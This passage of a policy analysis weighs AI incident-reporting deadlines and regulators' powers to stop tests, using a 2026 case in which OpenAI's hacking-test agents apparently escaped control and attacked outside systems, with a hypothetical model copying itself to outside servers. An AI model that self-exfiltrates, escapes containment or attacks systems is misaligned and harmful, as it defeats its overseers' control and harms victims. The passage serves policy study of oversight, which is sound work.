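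The length of the reporting deadline matters more when the activity continues after discovery. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers and runs there for months, its developer notices on day 3, and the authority needs four days to act after receiving a report. The authority could intervene on day 9 with a 48-hour deadline, but only on day 22 with a 15-day deadline.

In the summer of 2026, an early notice could mainly have affected later events. If OpenAI had notified an authority on 22 or 23 July, the authority could have told other developers to search their records about a week before Anthropic announced its three breaches. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, that warning could have come after the announcement. The authority could also have required OpenAI to warn victims as soon as it found them, and the message about the Medicare portal might then have been sent sooner. Both steps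 need an official who can ask questions and send warnings, but they don't require the power to order a stop.

With the power to stop tests, the authority could have suspended OpenAI's hacking tests in late July until an outsider had checked that agents could not escape. OpenAI did not announce its own pause until 18 August. We cannot say how much harm a suspension would have prevented, because it is unclear how many of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges happened between those dates.

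The authority would have had more than six weeks before the incident of 20 September under any of the three deadlines. A 48-hour rule would have given it only 13 more days than the 15-day rule. Whether it could have prevented the incident depends on what it was allowed to order. An emergency stop that ended once OpenAI had contained its agents would have expired long before September. To make a difference, the authority would have had to set conditions for restarting and check that OpenAI met them.

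California's proposed shutdown power might not have applied even in July. It is for companies that cannot or will not contain a dangerous model, and OpenAI began containing its agents on the day it identified them. An order would have made more sense while the agents were still attacking, but neither OpenAI nor the state knew then whose they were. Ortega's power to make developers improve their safeguards fits this kind of incident better, provided it also covers models still in testing.
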